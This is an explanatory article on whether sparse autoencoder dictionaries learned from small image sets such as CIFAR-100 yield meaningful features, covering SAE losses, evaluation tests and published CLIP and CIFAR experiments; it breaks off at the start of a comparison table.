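# Are sparse autoencoder features trained on small image datasets such as CIFAR-100 meaningful? The effect of training data scale

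## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and how to test whether it means anything

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list called a dictionary. Researchers inspect a direction by collecting the images for which the SAE uses it. If those images all show parrots, they label the direction "parrot". The technique became popular with language models and spread to vision models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone.

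The labels are useful only if the directions match real regularities in what the vision model represents. They may not if the SAE was trained on a small dataset. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, while ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs and some web collections have billions. No published experiment seems to train the same SAE at both ends of that range and compare the results. We therefore have to infer the effect of scale from experiments that vary related factors, which requires a clear idea of what an SAE does and what "meaningful" could mean.

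### From neurons to a dictionary

Neurons are the simplest parts of a network to examine, but they are often hard to interpret individually. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues show that a typical neuron in CLIP fires for a wide range of objects, from cellphones to rulers. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the usual explanation for them is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and each neuron takes part in many of them.

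An SAE is an attempt to find those directions again. It relies on sparsity: as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) put it in their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a whole dataset may span very many concepts while a single image contains few. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, which the vision model (the backbone) produces for one image patch or for a whole image. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

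$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The ReLU function turns negative values into zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, the latents, and $n$ is usually several times $d$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary atom $d_i$, normally of length one, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is just $b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training minimises

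$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents and so makes it costly to use many of them. The TopK variant drops the penalty and builds the limit into the encoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the average number of active latents per vector, L0, is $k$. With an L1 penalty, L0 has to be tuned by adjusting $\lambda$.

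Neither loss uses labels or any notion of a concept. This is the central criticism that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) make in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Training rewards a structure with many directions, few of them in use at once, and it is an extra assumption that these directions line up with human concepts.

### One vector, four atoms

An invented layer has three neurons and a dictionary of four atoms: $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ for cellphones, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ for grass, $d_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ for wood grain and $d_4 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for rulers. All biases are zero. A patch with a ruler on a wooden desk gives $x = (3, 4, 1)$. The first neuron's activation is 3, the same as three units of cellphone alone would produce.

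Two codes reconstruct $x$ exactly. The first, $z = (3, 4, 1, 0)$, copies the neurons. The second, $z = (0, 0, 1, 5)$, combines five units of ruler with one of wood to make $(3, 4, 1)$. Both have zero reconstruction error, so they differ in loss only through the L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.8 for the first code and 0.6 for the second, so the second has the lower loss. The minimum loss is 0.595, at $(0, 0, 0.95, 4.95)$, because the penalty slightly shrinks every active latent. Gao and colleagues count this shrinkage among the drawbacks of L1.

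If a TopK encoder's rows are copies of the atoms, as they are when Gao and colleagues start training, the four scores are 3, 4, 1 and 5. With $k = 1$ only the ruler latent survives, so $\hat{x} = (3, 4, 0)$, which omits the wood and has a squared error of 1. With $k = 2$ the grass latent survives too, so $\hat{x} = (3, 8, 0)$ and the error rises to 17. This happens because grass and ruler overlap (their inner product is 0.8) and the overlap is counted twice in the reconstruction. Training can partly correct this by turning the encoder's rows away from the atoms or by pushing the atoms apart. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, note that in theory a one-step encoder is guaranteed to find the right code only when the atoms overlap little. Their alternative, matching pursuit, picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. Here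 it would pick the ruler, leaving $(0, 0, 1)$, and then the wood.

The example also shows how poorly chosen images can spoil a dictionary. Suppose every ruler in the images lies on a wooden desk, always in the same proportion. A single atom pointing along $(3, 4, 1)$ then rebuilds the patch exactly with one latent of about 5.10, whereas the separate atoms need two latents that sum to 6. The merged atom has the lower loss under L1 and still rebuilds the patch exactly under TopK with $k = 1$, so the SAE learns "ruler on wood" as one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. This is probably the most direct reason to expect trouble from a small image set, because the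 fewer and more alike the images are, the more pairs of concepts always appear together.

### Two training sets

"An SAE trained on CIFAR-100" can describe two quite different SAEs, because one set of images trains the backbone and a second set produces the activations that train the SAE.

In one case, the backbone is CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million captioned images. A researcher runs the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images through it, saves the activations and fits an SAE to them. The directions in activation space come from CLIP's training, and CIFAR-100 only determines which of them have examples in the SAE's training data. CIFAR-100 has no class for musical instruments, so the SAE is unlikely to learn a violin atom, though CLIP almost certainly represents violins. In the other case, the backbone itself was trained on CIFAR-100, for example to classify its 100 classes. It may then have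 no violin direction, in which case even an SAE trained on a billion images would not find one.

Training the SAE on more images can help in the first case but can do little in the second. Most published vision work resembles the first case. For example, Pach and colleagues train SAEs on an already trained CLIP model's activations on ImageNet. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is an exception, since the image classifier InceptionV1 and the SAEs were both trained on ImageNet. It is also possible to learn a dictionary directly from pixels, without a backbone, as early work on sparse coding did.

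### Images, activation vectors and passes

The size of an SAE training set also has three parts: the number of images, the number of activation vectors taken from them, and the number of passes over those vectors. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and produces one vector per patch, usually plus one for the whole image, called the CLS token. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) run one version of DINOv2 on 224 by 224 pixel images, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of patches, or 256 patch vectors per image. The last column of the table below applies that rate to the relevant image collections.

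| Collection | Training images | Contents | Patch vectors in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32×32 photographs, 10 classes of animals and vehicles | 12.8 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 32×32 photographs, 100 classes of 500 images each | 12.8 million |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | Larger photographs, 1,000 object classes | 328 million |
| CC3M | about 3.3 million | Web images with cleaned-up captions | about 840 million |
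| LAION-2B | about 2.3 billion | Web images with English alt text | about 590 billion |

*Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) notes that CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many labelled examples per class. An SAE doesn't use the labels, but on CIFAR-100 it still trains on more kinds of things, with fewer images of each.

Published training runs combine the three numbers very differently. Pach and colleagues train for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, or about 410 million vectors in total. Their main CLIP experiments use only one vector per image, so just 1.28 million of these are distinct, and the SAE goes over them about 320 times. Stevens and colleagues train on 100 million patch vectors from the same collection, which is less than half of one pass because their CLIP model yields 196 patches per image. At the small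 end, the SAE in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) made 200 passes over 50,000 activation vectors. For comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 5 to 50 million vectors and one to three passes.

A CIFAR-100 run can therefore match almost any number of training vectors by repeating its images. With one vector per image, 8,192 passes add up to the same 410 million, but nothing after the first pass is new. Using patch vectors instead gives 12.8 million vectors per pass, but the 256 patches of one photograph are far from independent samples, and they add no new objects. When a 32-pixel image is stretched to 224 pixels, a 14-pixel patch also covers only a block of two by two original pixels, so most of its vector's information about the object must come from the rest of the image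 through the network's attention layers.

### Five tests of "meaningful"

People who call a dictionary meaningful may have any of five properties in mind. A dictionary can have some and lack others.

**Reconstruction of unseen images.** The standard measure is explained variance, also written $R^2$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always answering with the mean. The figure says little without L0 beside it, since reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches $d$. It also helps to know how many latents are dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million vectors without an activation. A CIFAR-100 run with one vector per image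 needs 200 passes to get that far.

The choice of images matters more than the formula. An SAE with 65,536 latents, 64 times the width of a 1,024-dimensional layer, has more atoms than CIFAR-100 has training images. It could assign one atom to each image, use one latent at a time and reconstruct every training vector perfectly without learning any concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ that reconstructs everything and is "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Measuring reconstruction on held-out images detects this kind of memorisation in a finite SAE. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes explained variance on a separate test split, which is sound practice. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of language models, mentions that without enough data its SAE fails to generalise to the validation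 set. All patches from one image should go in the same split, because otherwise information would leak from training to test. Even then, unseen CIFAR-100 images test only whether the dictionary works for CIFAR-100, so a claim about CLIP needs to be tested on images of other things.

**Coherence of a feature.** Here the question is whether the images that activate a latent share one recognisable property. Pach and colleagues measure it with their monosemanticity score. They pass a large set of images through a separate image encoder and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair. They also rescale the latent's activations $\tilde{a}_n$ to lie between 0 and 1. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images of a pair activate the latent:

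$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

A latent that fires at random scores roughly the average similarity of the image set, so a set containing only birds inflates every latent's score. The formula also varies between papers. The original divides by the total weight, while Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of pairs. If a latent fires at full strength on only 10 of 5,000 images, and those 10 all have a pairwise similarity of 0.9, it scores 0.9 by the original formula and about 0.000003 by theirs, so scores from the two versions cannot be compared.

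The automated interpretability score instead measures coherence through language, using a method that Chiaburu and colleagues adapted from work on language models. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and use a captioning model to describe every cell. For each latent, they select the ten images that activate it most. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of these and proposes a concept in one sentence. Using that sentence and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, the same model then predicts the activation in each cell. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect poor captions rather than a poor latent. A high score may also be misleading, since Gao and colleagues warn that explanations can score well even when they are far too broad. The two measures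 of coherence disagreed in the experiments of Chiaburu and colleagues.

(Dictionary learning has an older, unrelated use of the word. "Mutual coherence" is the largest overlap between two atoms, 0.8 in the example above, and it measures redundancy.)

**Coverage** is the share of the backbone's concepts that have a feature of their own. A dictionary with one flawless koala feature and nothing else of value would have low coverage. Nobody has a full list of the backbone's concepts, so researchers can't measure coverage directly and use a labelled sample instead. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on text and checked how well the best single latent predicts the answer to each. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares the images on which a latent is active with those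 that human annotators marked for an attribute. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and a latent is active on 80 images, 60 of them striped. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6, and the F1 score that combines them is 0.67.

A single latent can miss a concept that the dictionary represents, because the concept may be split across several latents, or a general feature may have gaps that more specialised latents fill. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match small groups of latents to an attribute, and average the F1 scores into a MATCHScore. A larger dictionary has more candidates and so produces more matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights.

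A match is only a correlation. If striped bellies always appear with a certain background, a latent for that background will match them too. Klotz and colleagues address this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, and check whether the matched latents switch on or off with that attribute. The "ruler on wood" atom would match rulers very well in the images it was learned from, but would fail to detect a ruler lying in the grass.

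**Reproducibility.** If the features are properties of the backbone, a second SAE trained on it should find them too. One way to check is to take each atom's highest cosine similarity to any atom in the other dictionary and average the results. This is the "mean max cosine similarity" that *Successor Heads* used to choose its training settings. It can overstate the agreement between dictionaries because several atoms can share the same best match. Suppose two atoms of dictionary A have similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 to the first atom of B, and only 0.2 and 0.1 to the second. The first atom of B is the best match for both, so the average is 0.875, although B's second atom has no close counterpart. Hungarian matching instead pairs the atoms one to one so that total similarity is highest. The best pairing here has similarities of 0.2 and 0.85, an average of 0.525.

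Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed disagree to some extent, so a comparison between a CIFAR-100 dictionary and an ImageNet dictionary needs the level of agreement between seeds as its baseline. Even strong agreement doesn't show that features are meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives practically the same components every time, but they usually mix many concepts. Similarly, if rulers appear only on wood in the training images, two SAEs could both learn a "ruler on wood" feature.

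**Effect on the backbone's output.** A feature may describe images well and play no part in what the model does with them. To find out, Stevens and colleagues change it and watch the output. They encode $x$ and reconstruct it, note the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, alter one latent, decode again, add the error back, and pass the result to whatever sits on top of the backbone, for instance a linear classifier of bird species. Because the error goes back in, everything else cancels and the altered vector is

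$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Switching off the ruler latent in the example turns $(3, 4, 1)$ into $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wood and nothing else.

This test is more demanding than the others in that it checks a prediction about the model's behaviour. But the formula also shows that some effect is easy to get. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a classifier's output, and so will switching off a polysemantic neuron. The result counts in the feature's favour only if the output changes as the label predicts, unrelated outputs stay mostly the same, and the predicted change is larger than an equally large push in a random direction would produce.

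## Dictionaries learned from CIFAR pixels

Sparse dictionaries are older than the networks that researchers now interpret with them. In the early work, $x$ held the pixel values of a small image patch, and each atom could be viewed as a small image. CIFAR-10 was a common source of patches, so we have direct evidence of what a sparse dictionary learns from 50,000 tiny images. Because there was no backbone with its own training set, everything in the dictionary came from these patches.

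### Edges from ten photographs

The idea came from neuroscience. Simple cells, in the first visual area of the mammalian brain, respond to edges at one place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such cells are what you get if you try to describe natural scenes with few active elements. They wrote each patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$ (atoms, in the SAE vocabulary) and minimised

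$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ penalises active coefficients. With $S(x)=|x|$ this is the L1 loss of an SAE. Their published run used $\log(1+x^2)$, and they report that the choice made little difference. The real difference from an SAE is the missing encoder. For every patch they searched for the best coefficients by iterative optimisation, and they adjusted the atoms after every hundred patches.

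Their training data was ten 512 by 512 pixel photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The 192 atoms settled after about 400,000 presentations of 16 by 16 patches, and nearly all of them became short, oriented edges or stripes at various scales. Principal component analysis on patches from natural scenes instead gave patterns spread across the whole patch. It gives much the same patterns for noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes, so its components reveal little about edges.

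Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images composed of components they had chosen, so the correct components were known, unlike those of natural images. The algorithm recovered these components even when they overlapped. This is some reason to think the edges are a real regularity of photographs rather than a by-product of the method.

Ten such photographs contain 2.6 million pixels. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 51 million, about twenty times as many.

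### The k-sparse autoencoder on CIFAR-10

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the slow search for coefficients with a single step. Their encoder computes $W^\top x + b$, then applies the TopK rule used in today's SAEs. The encoder and decoder share the matrix $W$.

For their CIFAR-10 experiment, they drew a million random 8 by 8 patches from the 50,000 training images. They evened out the contrast of each patch and then whitened it, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. An autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and $k=50$ learned what they describe as "localized Gabor filters". A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards its ends, so it responds to an edge or line of one orientation. This autoencoder, a relative of the modern SAE, learned roughly the same atoms from CIFAR-10 as had been found in the landscapes eighteen years earlier.

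It isn't surprising that 50,000 small images are enough for this. A square patch $w$ pixels wide fits into an image $n$ pixels wide at $(n-w+1)^2$ positions, so a CIFAR image has 625 positions for an 8-pixel patch. The whole training set contains about 31 million such patches, and Makhzani and Frey used about 20 per image. Since 50 of the 1,000 units are active on each patch, the average unit gets 50,000 examples in one pass over the million patches. By comparison, a feature for one of CIFAR-100's classes would have 500 example images.

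Neighbouring patches overlap heavily, sharing 56 of their 64 pixels. Like a vision transformer's patch vectors, they add no new objects, but this matters much less for learning edges. Moving the crop by a pixel moves the edge inside the patch, and a patch dictionary has to cover edges in every position. Edges also appear in almost any photograph, whatever its subject, and can cross an 8-pixel square in only a limited number of ways. I expect CIFAR-100 to give practically the same atoms as CIFAR-10, since the two sets differ in their classes but not in the number or size of their images.

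By the standards of the five tests, however, there is little evidence that these features are meaningful. For CIFAR-10, *k-Sparse Autoencoders* shows only a picture of the filters; its classification results are for handwritten digits and photographs of toys. A thousand filters also represent fewer than a thousand distinct concepts, because a dictionary learned from patches uses many atoms for the same horizontal edge at different positions. A follow-up paper, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), describes this redundancy and removes it with a convolutional version that slides each atom across the image. Trained on ImageNet patches of 48 by 48 pixels, this version learned 64 atoms of 11 by 11 pixels, including detectors for corners, circles and blobs. These are more varied than plain edges but are still low-level patterns, even though ImageNet is larger and richer than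 CIFAR-10.

### Useful dictionaries that nobody trained

We also can't tell what the filters are useful for by looking at them. At the time, researchers usually tested them through image classification. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, learned a dictionary from CIFAR-10 patches, computed its features at every position in an image, summed them within each quadrant and trained a linear classifier on the sums. They tried different learning algorithms in this pipeline and varied its other settings.

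Dictionary size strongly affected accuracy, which generally rose for every algorithm as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,600. With 1,600 features, a sparse autoencoder reached 73.4% on the test set, while K-means, which groups similar patches and uses the centre of each group as a feature, reached 77.9%. With 4,000 features, K-means reached 79.6%. K-means on whitened patches also produced edge filters very similar to those of the sparse autoencoder, so edge filters are not unique to sparse autoencoders.

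Larger patches, by contrast, didn't help. Among patches 6, 8 and 12 pixels wide, 6 worked best overall, and 12 was no better than the smaller sizes. Coates and colleagues suggest that large patches contain too much variation for the features to cover. A 6-pixel colour patch has 108 values and a 12-pixel patch has 432, so the larger patch may need more features or more data. The study didn't vary the amount of data, so the need for more data is a conjecture, but it's plausible because larger patterns can vary in more ways.

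Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, then asked how much the learning contributed. They separated the dictionary from the encoder, which turns a patch into features, and tried many combinations. Some of the dictionaries were not learned, including one made of random noise and one made of 1,600 patches drawn at random from the images. The table gives cross-validated accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two encoders. The sparse coding encoder solves an L1-penalized optimization problem for each patch. The soft threshold encoder takes the inner product of the patch and each atom and keeps only the amount above a fixed value.

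| Source of the 1,600 atoms | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly drawn patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, up to 10 atoms per patch | 79.0% | 79.4% |

The sparse autoencoder's dictionary did no better than random patches, and slightly worse with the soft threshold. On the official test set, random patches with the soft threshold scored 79.1%, compared with 80.1% for the best learned dictionary of the same size. A larger dictionary of 6,000 atoms scored 81.5%. Even a dictionary of noise scored about twice the 37.3% that Coates and colleagues quote for a classifier on raw pixels, so most of the benefit must come from encoding and pooling.

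Coates and Ng's explanation is that the atoms only need to cover the space of patches roughly, so that any new patch has a few atoms near it. They expect learning to matter more for small dictionaries, which have fewer atoms to cover that space.

A dictionary of 1,600 random patches needs at most 1,600 images, or about 3% of CIFAR-10, so a shortage of images was clearly not limiting these dictionaries, although the classifier on top still used all the labels. The success of random patches also weakens any argument that learned features are meaningful because they are useful. A random patch is just a sample of the data. If it supports a classifier nearly as well as a learned atom does, then good accuracy can't show that the learned atom has captured a concept. Modern SAEs need random baselines for the same reason.

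### Faces and cats from ten million video frames

CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, but none of these dictionaries could contain a whole one, because an 8-by-8-pixel patch covers only a sixteenth of the image. To find units for whole objects, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a much larger sparse autoencoder in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. It had nine layers and a billion parameters, and the training data was one 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on a thousand machines. The nine layers repeat filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation three times. Like an SAE, the network was trained without labels.

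They then looked for a unit that detects faces. They tested each unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces, and recorded its best accuracy across 20 thresholds. The best unit in the network reached 81.7%. The best units for human bodies and cat faces reached 76.7% and 74.8%. Always answering "no" gives 64.8% on each of these tests, so the famous cat unit, chosen as the best of all the units, was ten points more accurate than a constant answer. It carried real information about cats but was far from a reliable cat detector.

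Comparing the edges learned from CIFAR-10 with the faces learned from YouTube doesn't show that more data caused the difference, because the images and models also differed. Le and colleagues had 200 times as many images, but each image also had 39 times as many pixels, and their network had nine layers instead of one and a billion parameters instead of fewer than 200,000. They conjecture that earlier researchers missed high-level features because those researchers had shrunk both their datasets and their models, but they didn't train the big network on a small dataset to find out which mattered.

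Their other comparisons show that a huge dataset isn't enough on its own. The best first-layer unit reached 71.0% on faces, K-means on reduced versions of the images 72.5%, and a conventional six-layer autoencoder 70.9%. Le and colleagues also retrained their network after using a face detector to remove training images that contained faces. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, about the level of K-means, so the face unit depended on having faces in the training images. But this control mainly changes what the images show, so it is weak evidence about how many are needed.

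A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of images. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, kept the network (AlexNet, with five convolutional layers) and the number of training samples fixed, and changed only how many distinct photographs the samples came from. One version used all 1.28 million ImageNet images, and another used 1.28 million crops and distortions of a single photograph. Both networks were trained to tell which way up an image was. The researchers then tested what each layer had learned by training a linear classifier on its activations to recognise ImageNet classes.

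The single photograph did slightly better than the full dataset at the first layer (19.9% against 18.8%), almost as well at the second (30.2% against 31.7%), and much worse by the fifth (21.9% against 36.5%). The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since with BiGAN, a different training method, a thousand images gave a worse first layer than one image did. Still, the results agree well with the older work on sparse coding. Edges and textures can be learned from very few images, and CIFAR-100 has far more than enough images for that.

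The gap at the fifth layer is harder to apply to SAEs. Asano and colleagues trained the whole network from pixels, so it had to learn its object-level representations from its training images. An SAE trained on CLIP activations only has to find directions that are already there. It might need far fewer images to find a frog feature than a network needs to learn what frogs look like, or it might still miss every concept that rarely appears in its training images. Experiments on pixels can't show which is true.

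## CLIP dictionaries trained on ImageNet and on LAION

In 2024 several people trained SAEs on CLIP activations, some using just over a million ImageNet photographs and others about five million images from LAION-2B. They all used a pretrained backbone, so their results are more relevant to CIFAR-100 dictionaries than the pixel experiments are. But even the smallest run used about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-100 contains.

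### Fry's million photographs

Fry (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, trained an SAE on layer 22 of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer with 24 layers. Fry chose a late layer to get abstract features, and used only the CLS token to get features of the whole image. Each CLS vector has 1,024 entries, and the SAE has 64 times as many latents (65,536). Fry trained it with an L1 sparsity penalty and "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives inactive latents a training signal.

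The basic statistics look good, with an L0 of 26, an explained variance of 86%, and no dead latents in a test on 524,288 images. Fry also shows grids of the 16 images that most activate a given latent. Some grids show concepts that match none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including the First World War, Turkey, Disney, taxidermy, and animals eating other animals.

Fry picked these grids by hand, so they are weak evidence about the typical latent. The post also checks a few features with artificial images optimised to activate them. The image for "tennis" contains rackets, balls and the letters ATP (Association of Tennis Professionals). Fry also built a game in which players guess an image from its active latents. One commenter considered the game the only interpretability result that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked, but the post doesn't report how often players guess correctly.

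The same commenter was surprised that a million vectors were enough, since SAEs for even small language models use about a thousand times as many. Another commenter suggested that abstract concepts may be more useful for prediction in images than in text, where simple word sequences are already fairly predictive.

The vast majority of latents, however, fall into a cluster that fires very rarely and on apparently random images. Their encoder rows all point in nearly the same direction, so Fry treats the whole cluster as a single feature. In a smaller version with 16,384 latents, one image activated 6,458 of them at once, although the average was still about 26. Because the latents in the cluster fire occasionally, a count of dead latents misses them. A million images were enough to learn some striking features, but not enough to learn 65,536 different ones.

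Fry's explanation is that ImageNet is too narrow. More than a tenth of its classes are dogs, and a fairly small number of features may be enough to reconstruct most of what CLIP computes on it. This is plausible but untested, since Fry wanted to repeat the run on LAION-400M and couldn't get the data. Ghost grads may also have kept useless latents barely active, and the backbone may have contributed too.

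ImageNet also affects how the successful features look. The grid for "Italy" contains several ambulances and the grid for "Harry Potter" several bridges, which Fry calls by-products of the dataset. The "Italy" latent may stand for Italy, with ambulances among the Italian things in ImageNet, or it may be a merged feature, like "ruler on wood". Telling which would require Italian images from another collection. The "Italy" grid also includes a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it". The watermark would be illegible at CIFAR-100's resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, so CIFAR-100 probably contains far fewer of these incidental concepts, even per image.

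### Daujotas's two runs

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the final image embedding of a larger CLIP model, ViT-bigG/14. The first run used 1.4 million ImageNet images and 163,840 latents, 128 times the width of the embedding. It explained 88% of the variance, but only 35% of the latents were alive, meaning active on at least one image.

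An image generator can turn these embeddings into pictures, which shows what a feature does. Daujotas took the embedding of a plain template picture, set one latent to 7.5 times the highest activation in the data, and generated the resulting image. In a random sample of 200 such images, a human rater judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change. Google's Gemini model also wrote labels for the features, and a reviewer rated 63% of another 200 as good or great. Random samples are much better evidence than hand-picked grids, but Daujotas did not compare the features with random directions, so the 88% has no baseline.

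A follow-up post, *Case Study* (2024), describes a sparse autoencoder with 81,920 latents trained on 5 million LAION-2B images. About 26% of the latents were dead, L0 was about 60, and explained variance was 65%.

The share of dead latents fell from 65% to 26%, but the second dictionary is also half the size, so the drop isn't clear evidence that more data helped. The number of live latents rose only 5%, from about 58,000 to 60,620, with 3.6 times as many images. A latent also has more chances to fire once and count as alive when there are more images. Daujotas chose the second SAE by looking at samples of visualised features from several runs, but didn't repeat the ratings from the first post, so we can't tell whether the LAION features are any clearer.

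### Why explained variance can fall on varied images

Daujotas attributes the drop in explained variance from 88% to 65% to LAION's images, which are more varied and harder to compress. To see how this could happen, suppose each concept that varies across a collection contributes one unit of variance, and an SAE either captures a concept completely or misses it. If 10 concepts vary in a narrow collection, an SAE that captures 9 of them explains 90% of the variance. If 100 concepts vary in a broad collection, an SAE that captures 65 of them explains only 65%, even though it has about seven times as many features.

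A concept that doesn't vary across the training images has no effect on the score. If every image shows a dog, "dog" is part of the average activation vector. The bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ reproduces this average, so the SAE doesn't need a dog feature. Similarly, every CIFAR-100 image is blurry once it has been enlarged for CLIP, so an SAE trained on CIFAR-100 is unlikely to learn a "blurry" feature, although CLIP probably represents blur.

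An SAE can have a higher explained variance on a more varied collection of images. With the same squared error of 0.1, it scores 90% on a collection whose variance is 1 but only 80% on one whose variance is 0.5. Scores from different collections therefore can't show which dictionary is better. A fair comparison would run both SAEs on the same held-out images with the same L0. Daujotas's posts don't include one, and the first gives no L0, as two commenters pointed out. The 88% may be partly due to a larger number of active latents per image.

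### Eight layers on LAION

Even on one dataset, explained variance doesn't reliably show whether features are coherent. In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released SAEs for eight layers of a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, like Fry's, and uses TopK with $k = 32$. The SAEs were trained on 1.2 billion vectors, which is about one pass over all 257 vectors per image (256 patches and the CLS token) from 4.5 million LAION-2B images.

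In the coherence test, GPT-4o received two grids, each showing the nine images that most activate one latent, and another image that activates only one of the two latents. It had to pick the grid that the extra image belonged to, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Layer | Explained variance | Latents active on at least 10 of 500,000 images | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.763 | 0.1% | – |
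| 5 | 0.665 | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | 0.642 | 1.1% | – |
| 11 | 0.674 | 4.2% | 73.3% |
| 14 | 0.689 | 7.9% | 74.3% |
| 17 | 0.731 | 14.8% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 0.706 | 20.4% | 91.5% |
| 22 | 0.684 | 15.9% | 86.4% |

Layer 2 has the highest explained variance, but only 2 of the 2,048 latents examined were active often enough on the CLS token, too few for the test. Layers 14 and 22 have almost the same explained variance, but their accuracy differs by 12 points. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the accompanying post, recommends layer 20 as an alternative to the more usual layer 22, but warns that none of the findings is rigorous.

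The accuracy figures come from only 100 latents per layer. The test is also fairly easy, because two latents picked at random will often be unrelated. A latent for "vehicles" and one for "food" could both pass even if neither is specific.

The third column is also relevant to Fry's explanation for the nearly useless latents. At layer 22, about 84% of the latents in this sample were active on fewer than 10 of 500,000 images, although both training and test images came from LAION. Rarely active latents are evidently not limited to ImageNet. However, the two SAEs aren't quite comparable, because the LAION one also reconstructs patches, and latents that are inactive on the CLS token may be active on the patches.

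Their formula for explained variance is also unusual, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's own entries instead of the mean vector over the dataset. If all vectors share a large common part, reproducing that part can raise the SAE's score. The effect is probably small here, because they normalise the activations first. If each of the 1,024 entries then has a variance of one, the standard formula applied to their squared errors gives values within 0.03 of the published ones.

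### What else differs between the runs

| Run | Activations | SAE training images | Latents | L0 | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
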